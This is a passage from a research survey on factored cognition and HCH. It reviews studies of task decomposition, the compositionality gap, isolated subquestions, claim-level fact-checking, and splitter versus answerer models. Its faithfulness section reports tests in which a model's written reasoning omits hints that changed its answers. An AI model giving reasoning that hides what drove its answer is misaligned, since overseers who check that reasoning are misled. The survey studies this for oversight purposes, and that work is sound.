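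*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. A model with a splitting prompt writes the next step and names the handler to carry it out. A handler can be a model with its own solved examples, an ordinary program such as a search engine, or another splitting prompt. As in self-ask, the splitting model sees each reply before it writes the next step, but here the replies come from separate handlers. Because a handler can split its task again, this design comes closest to the tree in HCH.

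One test asked for the third letter of each word in a name. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 often failed to find a letter by its position, so Khot and colleagues split that subtask as well. One call listed the letters of a word with their positions, and another picked the right one. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy on names of four and five words, while chain of thought fell noticeably. The researchers traced the remaining errors to the calls that handled the subtasks and found none in the splits. In one case, a call had the correct numbered list for "Nancy" and still picked "c" as the third letter.

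In another test the model had to reverse a list of words. The splitter halved the list, called itself on each half until the pieces had only three words, and joined the results in the opposite order. With this recursion davinci-001, a weaker model, approached the performance of davinci-002, which could already do the task. When Khot and colleagues wrote out the same recursive procedure as a single chain of thought, davinci-001 failed because the text became too long and convoluted. The weaker model needed pieces small enough to handle reliably and a rule for cutting lists down to that size, which the researchers supplied.

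The gains again shrank with weaker base models. On questions about invented films and awards, decomposed prompting beat chain of thought with the stronger GPT-3 models, but both methods scored lower with weaker models and close to zero with the much smaller curie. On questions that need several searches, using Flan-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, to answer the subquestions came close to using the larger Codex for everything. Flan-T5 XXL did not write the subquestions, because only models of GPT-3's size could reliably split questions in the required format.

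An extra call can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. Chain-of-thought systems of the time usually found the final answer by searching the text for the words "answer is", and missed it when the model had phrased its conclusion differently. Khot and colleagues used a second call to extract the answer instead, which raised the score on GSM8K problems from 36% to 50.6%, a far larger gain than least-to-most prompting made on the same benchmark.

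### EleutherAI's arithmetic experiments

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test made explicitly for factored cognition, using GPT-3 on arithmetic. In one experiment, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 by repeatedly working out the innermost part and rewriting the whole expression, until it reached −30. In the other, it evaluated functions defined in terms of each other, where each value depends on two values of the function below. One kind of call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, and another combined them once they were known. The baseline in both experiments was GPT-3 answering directly.

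| Depth | Nested, written out in steps | Nested, direct | Functions, split across calls | Functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-3 did much better at every depth when it worked in steps, but the two experiments support factored cognition to different degrees. GPT-3 evaluated the nested expressions in one continuous call, an early form of chain of thought, so that experiment shows that writing out steps works better than answering at once. Only the functions needed a tree of calls, and EleutherAI did not compare that tree with GPT-3 reasoning freely in a single call.

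The scores also fell quickly. At depth 3 nearly half of the nested answers were malformed, often because GPT-3 mismatched the brackets, and the tree of function calls was almost never right. The second result may understate what GPT-3 could do, because the examples in the combining prompt contain mistakes. One gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44.

EleutherAI also tried MathQA, a set of maths word problems with five answer choices. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, about what guessing would give, even with five worked solutions in the prompt. EleutherAI suspects that the solutions skipped the hard part, deciding what to calculate. MathQA has no fixed procedure for splitting a problem, unlike EleutherAI's arithmetic tasks and the last-letters task.

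### The compositionality gap

Splitting can only help if a model can answer the parts of a question that it gets wrong as a whole. Press and colleagues measured how often this happens on two-step questions, where the second step depends on the answer to the first. They took the questions where the model answered both steps correctly on their own, and called the share it got wrong when asked the combined question the compositionality gap. If a model answers both steps correctly for 80 questions but gets only 48 of the combined questions right, the gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%.

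In 2022, the gap between how well GPT-3 models handled single steps and how well they handled combined questions did not shrink as the models grew. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, larger models improved faster on single steps than on combined questions. If that had continued, a bigger base model would have known more facts without getting any better at combining them. The Decoder reports that self-ask narrowed the gap and closed it in some of the models.

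Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models and found that the gap does shrink with size, though more and more slowly. They used four kinds of two-step task, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, and asked for the answer straight away. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Press and colleagues, who asked their questions in full sentences, because Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts were bare lists of inputs and outputs.

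The gap was smaller for models that reason before they answer. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation from the same company. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning model. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that it is hard to say what caused o4-mini's improvement because the model is proprietary.

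The average also combines very different results for different kinds of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner et al., 2024) excluded questions that a model might answer from familiar word associations. Without written reasoning, the best models correctly combined two known facts in 80% of cases when the linking fact was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

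Newer models can do more of this without writing out the steps. In early 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported how well models answered multi-step questions with no written reasoning. One example asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Some of the errors come from facts the models did not know, because the scores measure only accuracy. The models also counted to 300 before answering, which gave them extra text to process but no useful information. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%. EleutherAI had tried similar padding with GPT-3, and it made the answers slightly worse.

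Small models still do much worse on combined questions than on the single steps. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered at least 19 of 20 questions correctly at each single step but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. They often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

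Models of similar size and knowledge can differ in how well they combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that knew the dates of events about equally well. Each model was asked which of two events came first, using only pairs for which it had given both dates consistently when the request was rephrased. Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, failed none of its 17 questions. Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3, trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 47% of 19. The samples are small, but the differences are large, and a test of factual knowledge alone would not have shown which model would be a poor node for combining answers.

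The rate of these failures also fell by a factor of three to five when Yu and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering. On short chains of facts, a single call that writes out its steps can therefore recover much of what explicit subquestions could.

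## Does it help to answer each subquestion in isolation?

A person in HCH who receives a subquestion sees only that subquestion and whatever context the asker passed along. Isolation lets the tree grow, because nobody has to read the whole problem, but the person answering can't recover anything the asker left out. Least-to-most prompting avoided this by letting every call read all the earlier subquestions and answers. Two studies from 2023 compared isolated calls with a single call that did the same work. Isolation raised accuracy by about eight points in the study that checked claims and lowered it by about four in the study that answered questions.

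### Checking a summary one claim at a time

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, looked for hallucinations in summaries, which they define as claims that the source material does not support, even if the claims are true. They worked at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Their method has three steps:

1. A model lists the claims in the summary.
2. For each claim, a fresh call reads the source document and that one claim, and judges whether the document supports it. With GPT-4, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to the word "Yes". GPT-3.5 did not reveal its probabilities, so they counted its written "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0.
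3. The researchers multiply the results to get the probability that the whole summary is correct, and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose a summary makes four claims, and the checker gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.60. The product is about 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, the summary counts as hallucinated, mostly because of the last claim. (The formula printed in the paper flags summaries whose probability of being correct is *above* the threshold, which would flag the good ones. This appears to be a slip.)

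Multiplying the scores also penalises longer summaries. If the checker gives every claim 0.95, a summary with three claims scores 0.86 and one with ten claims scores 0.60, so the longer one fails even though none of its claims looks doubtful. With yes-or-no verdicts, a single "No" makes the whole summary fail, so a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would flag 40% of the ten-claim summaries that contain no errors.

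George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on the summarisation part of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle hallucination. They used 4,000 items for the test and another 1,000 to set the threshold.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after a few examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| List and check all claims in one prompt | 63.3% | Not tested |
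| Check each claim in a separate call | 71.2% | 76.2% |

GPT-3.5 gained ten points over chain of thought. Listing the claims within one prompt added about two points, and moving each check into its own call added about eight more. Some of those eight may come from the extra room a separate call gives the model to reason about each claim, rather than from isolation. GPT-4 gained only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. It scored 30.9% when answering directly, which is worse than guessing, and the researchers suspect that the prompt, which they took from earlier work, was the cause.

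They then used the same checks to correct summaries. For each of 200 questions people had asked Elicit, models summarised the abstracts of eight papers. A separate call compared each sentence with the abstracts it cited and wrote a critique if they did not support it. The model then revised its summary to address the critiques. The average number of hallucinations the checkers reported per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4, from 0.93 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. When GPT-4 instead criticised its whole summary in one call and then revised it, the average rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The prompt for that call demanded "VERY harsh" feedback, which may have led it to criticise correct sentences.

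The two starting figures for GPT-4, 1.26 in the main table and 1.55 in the text, are for the same kind of summary. The count was 1.55 hallucinations when GPT-4 judged its own summaries and 0.84 when GPT-3.5 judged them. The main table averages over the two judges, although a plain average would be 1.20.

These counts also depend heavily on which model is the judge. When GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's summaries, revising them with GPT-3.5's critiques did not help (0.89 before, 0.98 after), but revising them with GPT-4's own critiques halved the count to 0.45. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, its own critiques lowered the count from 0.97 to 0.66, while GPT-4's lowered it only to 0.85. Each judge gave lower counts to summaries revised with its own critiques. Fresh contexts don't remove errors that a model makes every time, so errors shared by the critic and the judge can make a revision look better than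 it is.

George and Stuhlmüller also checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed every time it passed a claim but only 66% of the time when it flagged one, so they estimate that the true hallucination rate is two-thirds of the reported one. Contractors without expert knowledge who were given the same task agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims. Even a task as small as comparing one claim with one abstract may therefore need a skilled person at the node.

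### Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested isolation on questions instead of claims. The team, mostly from Anthropic, used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and called the isolated method factored decomposition.

One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. One call splits this into two subquestions, asking when each band formed. Two fresh calls, which see neither the original question nor each other's subquestion, answer 1996 and 2004. A final call reads the original question with both answers and answers yes. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the splitting call waits for that answer and includes it in the subquestion in the next round.

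The researchers compared this with chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one call. They drew 300 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions need several steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

| Question set | Direct answer, after examples | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
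|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Splitting a question into subquestions within one context was about as accurate as chain of thought. Answering the subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points. The isolated version was still more accurate on average than answering directly without written reasoning, but it was less accurate on OpenBookQA.

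Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes generated subquestions that a fresh call to the model could not answer without more context. It might then repeat the subquestion, and again get no answer, instead of rewording it. The researchers had already added examples to the prompt to prevent such failures.

### Faithfulness

The team accepted some loss of accuracy to get reasoning that people can check. Checking a model's written reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so the team used three kinds of indirect test to measure it.

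They first cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the first lines, it did not need the rest. The score is roughly the share of shortened versions that change the answer, averaged over all the places to cut. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue, and counted how often its final answer changed. Lastly, they added hints that pushed the model towards a particular answer, either by making "A" the correct answer to every example in the prompt or by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned these hints in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy shows that something other than the written reasoning influenced the answer.

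| Test | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when every example had answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

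The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise. The user's wrong suggestion about the final answer had a much larger effect, enough to reverse the ranking by accuracy. Subtracting the losses it caused from the averages leaves chain of thought at about 65% and isolated subquestions at about 73%. A call that answers a subquestion, such as when a band formed, never sees the suggestion. The calls that split the question and combine the answers do see it, which probably explains why isolation did not remove the whole effect.

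If HCH's final answer depends on its written steps, people can inspect those steps to find out why it answered as it did. But this dependence also makes a mistake in any step more dangerous. In the experiment, inserting one mistake changed a third of the final answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues caution that they tested only one model and have no direct record of its real reasoning to compare with these measures.

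### Why the two results differ

The two studies gave their isolated calls very different amounts of information. A call that checks a claim gets a full sentence and the document that should support it, which is nearly everything the task needs. A call that answers a subquestion gets only what the splitting call wrote down, which may leave out context from the original question. This kind of missing context led a summariser to turn a request for a dance into one for "her hand in marriage". In Xu and colleagues' formula, isolation does little harm when each part carries its own context. Otherwise it lowers the task share, which a stronger base model cannot restore.

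Current AI agents have the same drawback when they hand work to subagents, which are separate model calls with their own contexts. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the main agent has to repeat relevant information for each subagent, because subagents cannot see the main context. In return, the main agent has less to read and can reason better. A person in HCH faces the same choice with every subquestion. More context takes longer to write and gives the copy more to read, but with less context the copy may give a good answer to the wrong question.

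### Hiding the model's first draft

Isolation also keeps a model from repeating its own mistakes. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the facts in it, answers them and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked only where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

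The researchers varied how much the model could see while it answered the checking questions. In the joint version, it wrote and answered them in one call with the draft in view. In the two-step version, a second call answered all the questions without the draft. In the factored version, the model answered each question in a separate call. The base model was Llama 65B. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct.

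| Task | First draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | Not reported | 63.7 |

On the two small list tests (56 and 55 questions), hiding the draft improved precision, but separating the questions from one another made no consistent difference. On biographies, the combining step mattered more than isolation. Adding a call that compared each answer with the draft raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than the switch from the joint to the factored method.

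Most of the improvement on the lists came from deleting names. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. It is easier to recall where a given person was born than to think of people born in a given city. The comparison shows that the model had knowledge it did not use while writing the list. Checking can bring out that knowledge, but Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the model's abilities still limit the improvement.

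Models often have trouble ignoring an earlier mistake they can see. In *MoE-Context* (2026), a model retried problems after a failed attempt. When it could see the failed attempt, it copied the earlier wrong value in 26 of 30 cases and answered correctly in 3. When the attempt was hidden, it copied the wrong value in 5 cases and answered correctly in 16. In all five, the model's own note about the failed attempt repeated the wrong value, and hiding those notes as well eliminated the copying. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models that correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong were generally still influenced by it on a number puzzle called Game of 24, although some of Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered well.

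The evidence that isolation helps is weaker for reviewing finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model finds errors in its own output better in a fresh session than by reviewing it repeatedly in the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed that data using F1, a score that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores are low, so most of the difficulty was in spotting errors at all.

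Isolation also helped in a small *MoE-Context* test of two-part questions. One call that saw everything answered 4 of 30 questions correctly, while separate lookups that each saw one file answered 12 of 30. The individual lookups succeeded 38 times out of 60 (63%). If both lookups must succeed and their errors are independent, the expected score is about 40%, or 12 of 30, which matches the result. Isolation removed the interference between the two parts, leaving the base model's error rate on each lookup as the limit.

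### When splitting claims makes fact-checking worse

George and Stuhlmüller's two models suggest that splitting helps a weak checker more than a strong one, and fact-checking researchers have tested this. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small specialised checker of the same name, reports that checking claims in pieces made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much.

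In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) varied the checker and the text length, and tried three published prompts for splitting the text into subclaims. Their systems searched for evidence for each subclaim separately. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Text to check | Checker | Not split | Best of the three splits | Worst of the three splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
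| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weaker) | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck (weaker) | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini (stronger) | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

All three splits hurt the stronger checker, a MiniCheck model, on single claims. The best split helped the same model on the longer ChatGPT answers, so whether splitting helped depended on the text as well as the model. The gains were small, and the checkers that gained started close to chance.

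Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a trade-off, which in words is:

accuracy without splitting = accuracy on the whole text × (1 − noise from one search)

accuracy with splitting = accuracy on the parts × (1 − splitting errors) × (1 − noise from all the searches)

Suppose checking a whole text loses 5% of accuracy to its one search, while checking it in parts loses 8% to splitting errors and 12% to the several searches. A weak checker that, before these losses, is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% on parts would go from 57% to 65% when the text is split. A strong checker that is 88% accurate on whole texts and 92% on parts would fall from 84% to 74%. These numbers are illustrative, since Hu and colleagues did not measure the sources of noise separately. They did test the trade-off by joining one to nine sentences into a text and splitting it into different numbers of subclaims.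 For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Many splitting errors left out necessary context. One text said that the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on its performance in combat and on meeting the military's needs. One of the prompts turned this into subclaims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations". A fresh call can't check that without knowing what the factor affects or what "its" refers to. Asking the splitter to find and repair such errors raised that prompt's score with GPT-4o mini on ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the score without splitting.

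The best size for a subclaim also depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that Llama 3 8B was most confident on subclaims with one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident on subclaims with four. They trained a small program to choose the size that made each checker most confident, which improved accuracy on one set of claims. On a harder set, the checker mostly became more confident without becoming more accurate, which they attribute to the checker's weakness.

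Each subclaim also needs the right evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Twitter rumours that a GPT-3.5 model had split into subclaims. Doctoral students judged each subclaim and marked the sentences of evidence that bore on it, and Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumour. Its F1 was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when the prompt gave each subclaim with its own evidence and a correct verdict. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every subclaim, F1 was 0.587, a gain too uncertain to rely on. Matched evidence helped the combining call only when that call also had reliable verdicts on the subclaims. Without the verdicts, F1 with matched evidence was 0.549, which was worse than not splitting.

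Splitting can also improve the search for evidence. Among claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports the largest gains for those that were partly correct, because separate questions retrieved better evidence for them.

Checking claims separately also can't detect what a text leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with newer models. The study used only single calls, so it concerns what to split, not isolation. The judges decided whether a reference text fully or only partly supported an answer. In the ASQA set, half of the answers were exact copies of the reference and half contained only part of it.

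| Judge | Judge the answer as a whole | Split the answer into claims | Split the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer into claims and judging each separately hurt every judge, including the strongest, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. Rewording the prompt to ask about completeness did not close the gap. Splitting the reference instead worked much better, although this amounts to the check that defined the correct labels here. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference rather than omitting parts of it, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole. A person in HCH who sent each claim in a report to a separate copy could catch false claims but not omissions, because no copy would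 receive a claim that the report left out.

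## Does the model that splits the task matter more than the model that answers the parts?

When one model does every job in a tree, a low score does not show whether the model wrote bad subquestions or answered good ones badly. The GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested failed mostly at splitting problems on GSM8K and only at answering subquestions on the last-letter task. The strength of a base model therefore includes at least two skills, and a model can have one without the other.

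Researchers can measure the two skills separately by having one model write the subquestions (the splitter) and another answer them (the answerer), then testing every pairing of weak and strong models. Suppose a weak model scores 20% when it does both jobs and a strong model scores 60%. If a strong splitter with a weak answerer scores 25%, and a weak splitter with a strong answerer scores 55%, most of the difference between the models comes from answering. In HCH the same person does both jobs, so only the pairings that use one model for both resemble HCH directly. The mixed pairings show whether splitting or answering limits the score when one model does both.

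### Three sizes of one model in both roles

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They paired each size as splitter with each size as answerer, giving nine pairings, and tested them on 617 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The splitter wrote a plan listing the subtasks and the earlier subtasks each one depended on. The answerer then carried out each subtask in a separate call that included the earlier results.

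| Splitter | 1.5B answerer | 7B answerer | 14B answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.7% | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| 7B | 15.0% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| 14B | 17.9% | 44.3% | 53.2% |

When the smallest model fills both roles, replacing only the splitter with a 14B model adds 5 points, while replacing only the answerer adds 26. Liu and colleagues conclude that enlarging the answerer helps more, and they advise using a strong model for answering and one that can follow basic instructions for splitting.

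Most of that advantage comes from how weak the 1.5B answerer is. When the 7B model fills both roles, switching to a 14B splitter adds 5.1 points and switching to a 14B answerer adds 4.0, a gap of about seven problems between the two gains. Splitting and answering therefore matter about equally for the two larger models. Good plans also help better answerers more. Replacing the 1.5B splitter with the 14B one adds 5 points for the 1.5B answerer, 9 for the 7B and 15 for the 14B. This fits the threshold claim, since skill at splitting helps only when the answerer can handle the pieces.

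Two features of the design make the answerer matter more. Every answering call includes the original question, so a strong answerer can work around a poor plan. The answerer also combines the results, because the last subtask produces the final answer. Besides, this kind of splitting didn't help much on these problems. When GPT-4o mini did every job, it scored 48.0% with this method and 50.1% with chain of thought.

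Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. When the 14B Qwen model wrote the plans, the reasoning versions were better answerers at all three sizes. To compare the models at splitting, the researchers counted plans that broke the required format. The ordinary 1.5B and 7B models broke it often and their reasoning versions much less often, but the 14B reasoning version broke it more often than the ordinary one. This count doesn't measure the quality of the valid plans, so it is weak evidence about whether reasoning improves splitting.

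### Which skill a small model can learn

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the skills differently, by teaching each one to a small model and testing what it learns. The teacher was GPT-3.5 and the student was Vicuna-13B, an open model. The splitter writes up to three subquestions. The answerer then reads them with the original question and works through them all in one call. The paper uses GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten two-step questions such as when the world's longest bridge opened.

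| Splitter | Answerer | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| Vicuna trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Before any training, the answerer mattered far more than the splitter. Using Vicuna as the splitter lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while using it as the answerer lowered them by 22 to 37.

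After training on GPT-3.5's subquestions, Vicuna split questions about as well as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and DROP and nearly as well on Bamboogle. Training Vicuna to answer questions improved its results on GSM8K, though it remained far behind GPT-3.5, and made its results on DROP worse. One reason was that the trained model sometimes gave the answer to a subquestion as its final answer.

An example from DROP shows what the student learned. The question is how many field goals two American football teams kicked in the first half. Untrained Vicuna asked which teams were playing, what the scores were and who led at the end. GPT-3.5 and trained Vicuna both asked how many field goals each team kicked in the first half.

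Wu and colleagues argue that splitting is abstract and takes little knowledge, so a few demonstrations can teach it, while answering depends on knowing many facts. They compare splitting to a physics theorem, which is hard to discover but easy to learn. Their evidence that the skill carries over to new material is weaker than it looks. A splitter trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, above untrained Vicuna's 47.1, but one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, almost the same as untrained Vicuna's 62.9. The trained answerers transferred much worse, scoring 8.0 and 11.3 on the set they had not trained on.

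The team also tried GPT-4 as the answerer. On GSM8K it scored 88.5 with Vicuna's subquestions, 90.5 with GPT-3.5's and 91.5 with the trained splitter's, so an answerer that strong hardly needs a good split. Replacing untrained Vicuna with the trained splitter helped GPT-3.5, the answerer of middling strength, the most. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained 9.5 points, against 2 for Vicuna and 3 for GPT-4. On DROP, it gained 15 points, against 7 for Vicuna and 2 for GPT-4.

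Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, had already trained a small splitter to work with a larger answerer. Their system, DaSLaM, has four steps:

1. The answerer, text-davinci-003, tries the problem with chain of thought.
2. The splitter, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, reads the problem and this attempt and writes subquestions.
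3. The answerer works through the subquestions in order.
4. The answerer tries the original problem again, with all of this in its prompt.

The splitter first learned to imitate about 7,000 examples of subquestions written by text-davinci-003. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when its subquestions mentioned the quantities in the problem, guided the answerer through operations in the right order, brought the answerer's reasoning closer to a reference solution, and led to a correct final answer.

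On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, text-davinci-003 scored 41.6% with chain of thought and 45.4% when it also wrote the subquestions. A trained splitter less than a tenth of its size raised the score to 54.5%, above the 50.4% that GPT-4 reached with a few examples. Most of the gain remained (53.2%) when the splitter did not see text-davinci-003's first attempt, so a second try does not explain it. The first attempt mattered more on number theory problems from MATH, where the score rose from 14.4% to 18.4% when the splitter did not see it and to 26.1% when it did.

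The same splitter helped weak answerers much less. On AQuA, it raised LLaMA 13B from 17.7% to 22.0% and LLaMA 33B from 20.0% to 26.8%. The questions have five options, so the smaller model stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training LLaMA 13B itself to solve the problems raised its score only to 19.4%.

DaSLaM's splitter may also have supplied part of the solution. In one example, the answerer confused a number with its square, and a subquestion then asked for the number itself. The splitter learns to write such hints from rewards based on reference solutions. The gain therefore shows how much a well-informed splitter can add, and a model that only reworded a problem it did not know how to solve would add less. When DaSLaM failed, the splitter had often asked questions the answerer could not yet answer, because the splitter wrote them all before seeing any replies.

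### When people repair the program

People can split the task instead of a model. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) kept text-davinci-002 as the answering model while people improved the program around it. They started with a simple program for answering questions about research papers, ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, and read a record of every call to find the step that had failed. They fixed that step and repeated the process. The final scores come from papers they had set aside.

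| Task | Before | After | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing (QASPER) | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The starting program had two steps. A small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph. In 80% of the errors on the treatment task, text-davinci-002 wrongly answered that the paper did not mention the matter. In all 51 of these cases, the ranking model had picked a paragraph without the answer. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the score rose from 53% to 77%. Poor selection therefore accounted for 24 of the 47 points missing from a perfect score, and the answering step accounted for the other 23.

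Two changes brought most of the improvement on this task, and neither altered the basic split into selecting and answering. Reppert and colleagues replaced the small ranking model with the stronger text-davinci-002, which raised the score to 61%, and then added solved examples to the answering prompt, which raised it to 70%. Adding steps often lowered the score. Discarding redundant paragraphs reduced it from 61% to 54%, as did adding missing context to each paragraph.

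The placebo task also shows how easily a person can misjudge which part of a split is useful. To decide whether a trial had a placebo, the team wrote one branch that followed their own reasoning by listing the trial's groups and asking whether any looked like a placebo group. A second branch asked the same question of every paragraph and pooled the replies. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and almost all of the gain came from the second branch. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on this question but only 10% on describing the placebo.

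The program that the team had tuned on medical trials also worked best on QASPER, with only the examples changed. So people can get much more from an unchanged model by tuning the program around it, and some of what they learn carries over to another field. But the team had correct answers to compare against while tuning, which nobody inside an HCH tree would have for a new question.

### Tasks where the splitter matters more

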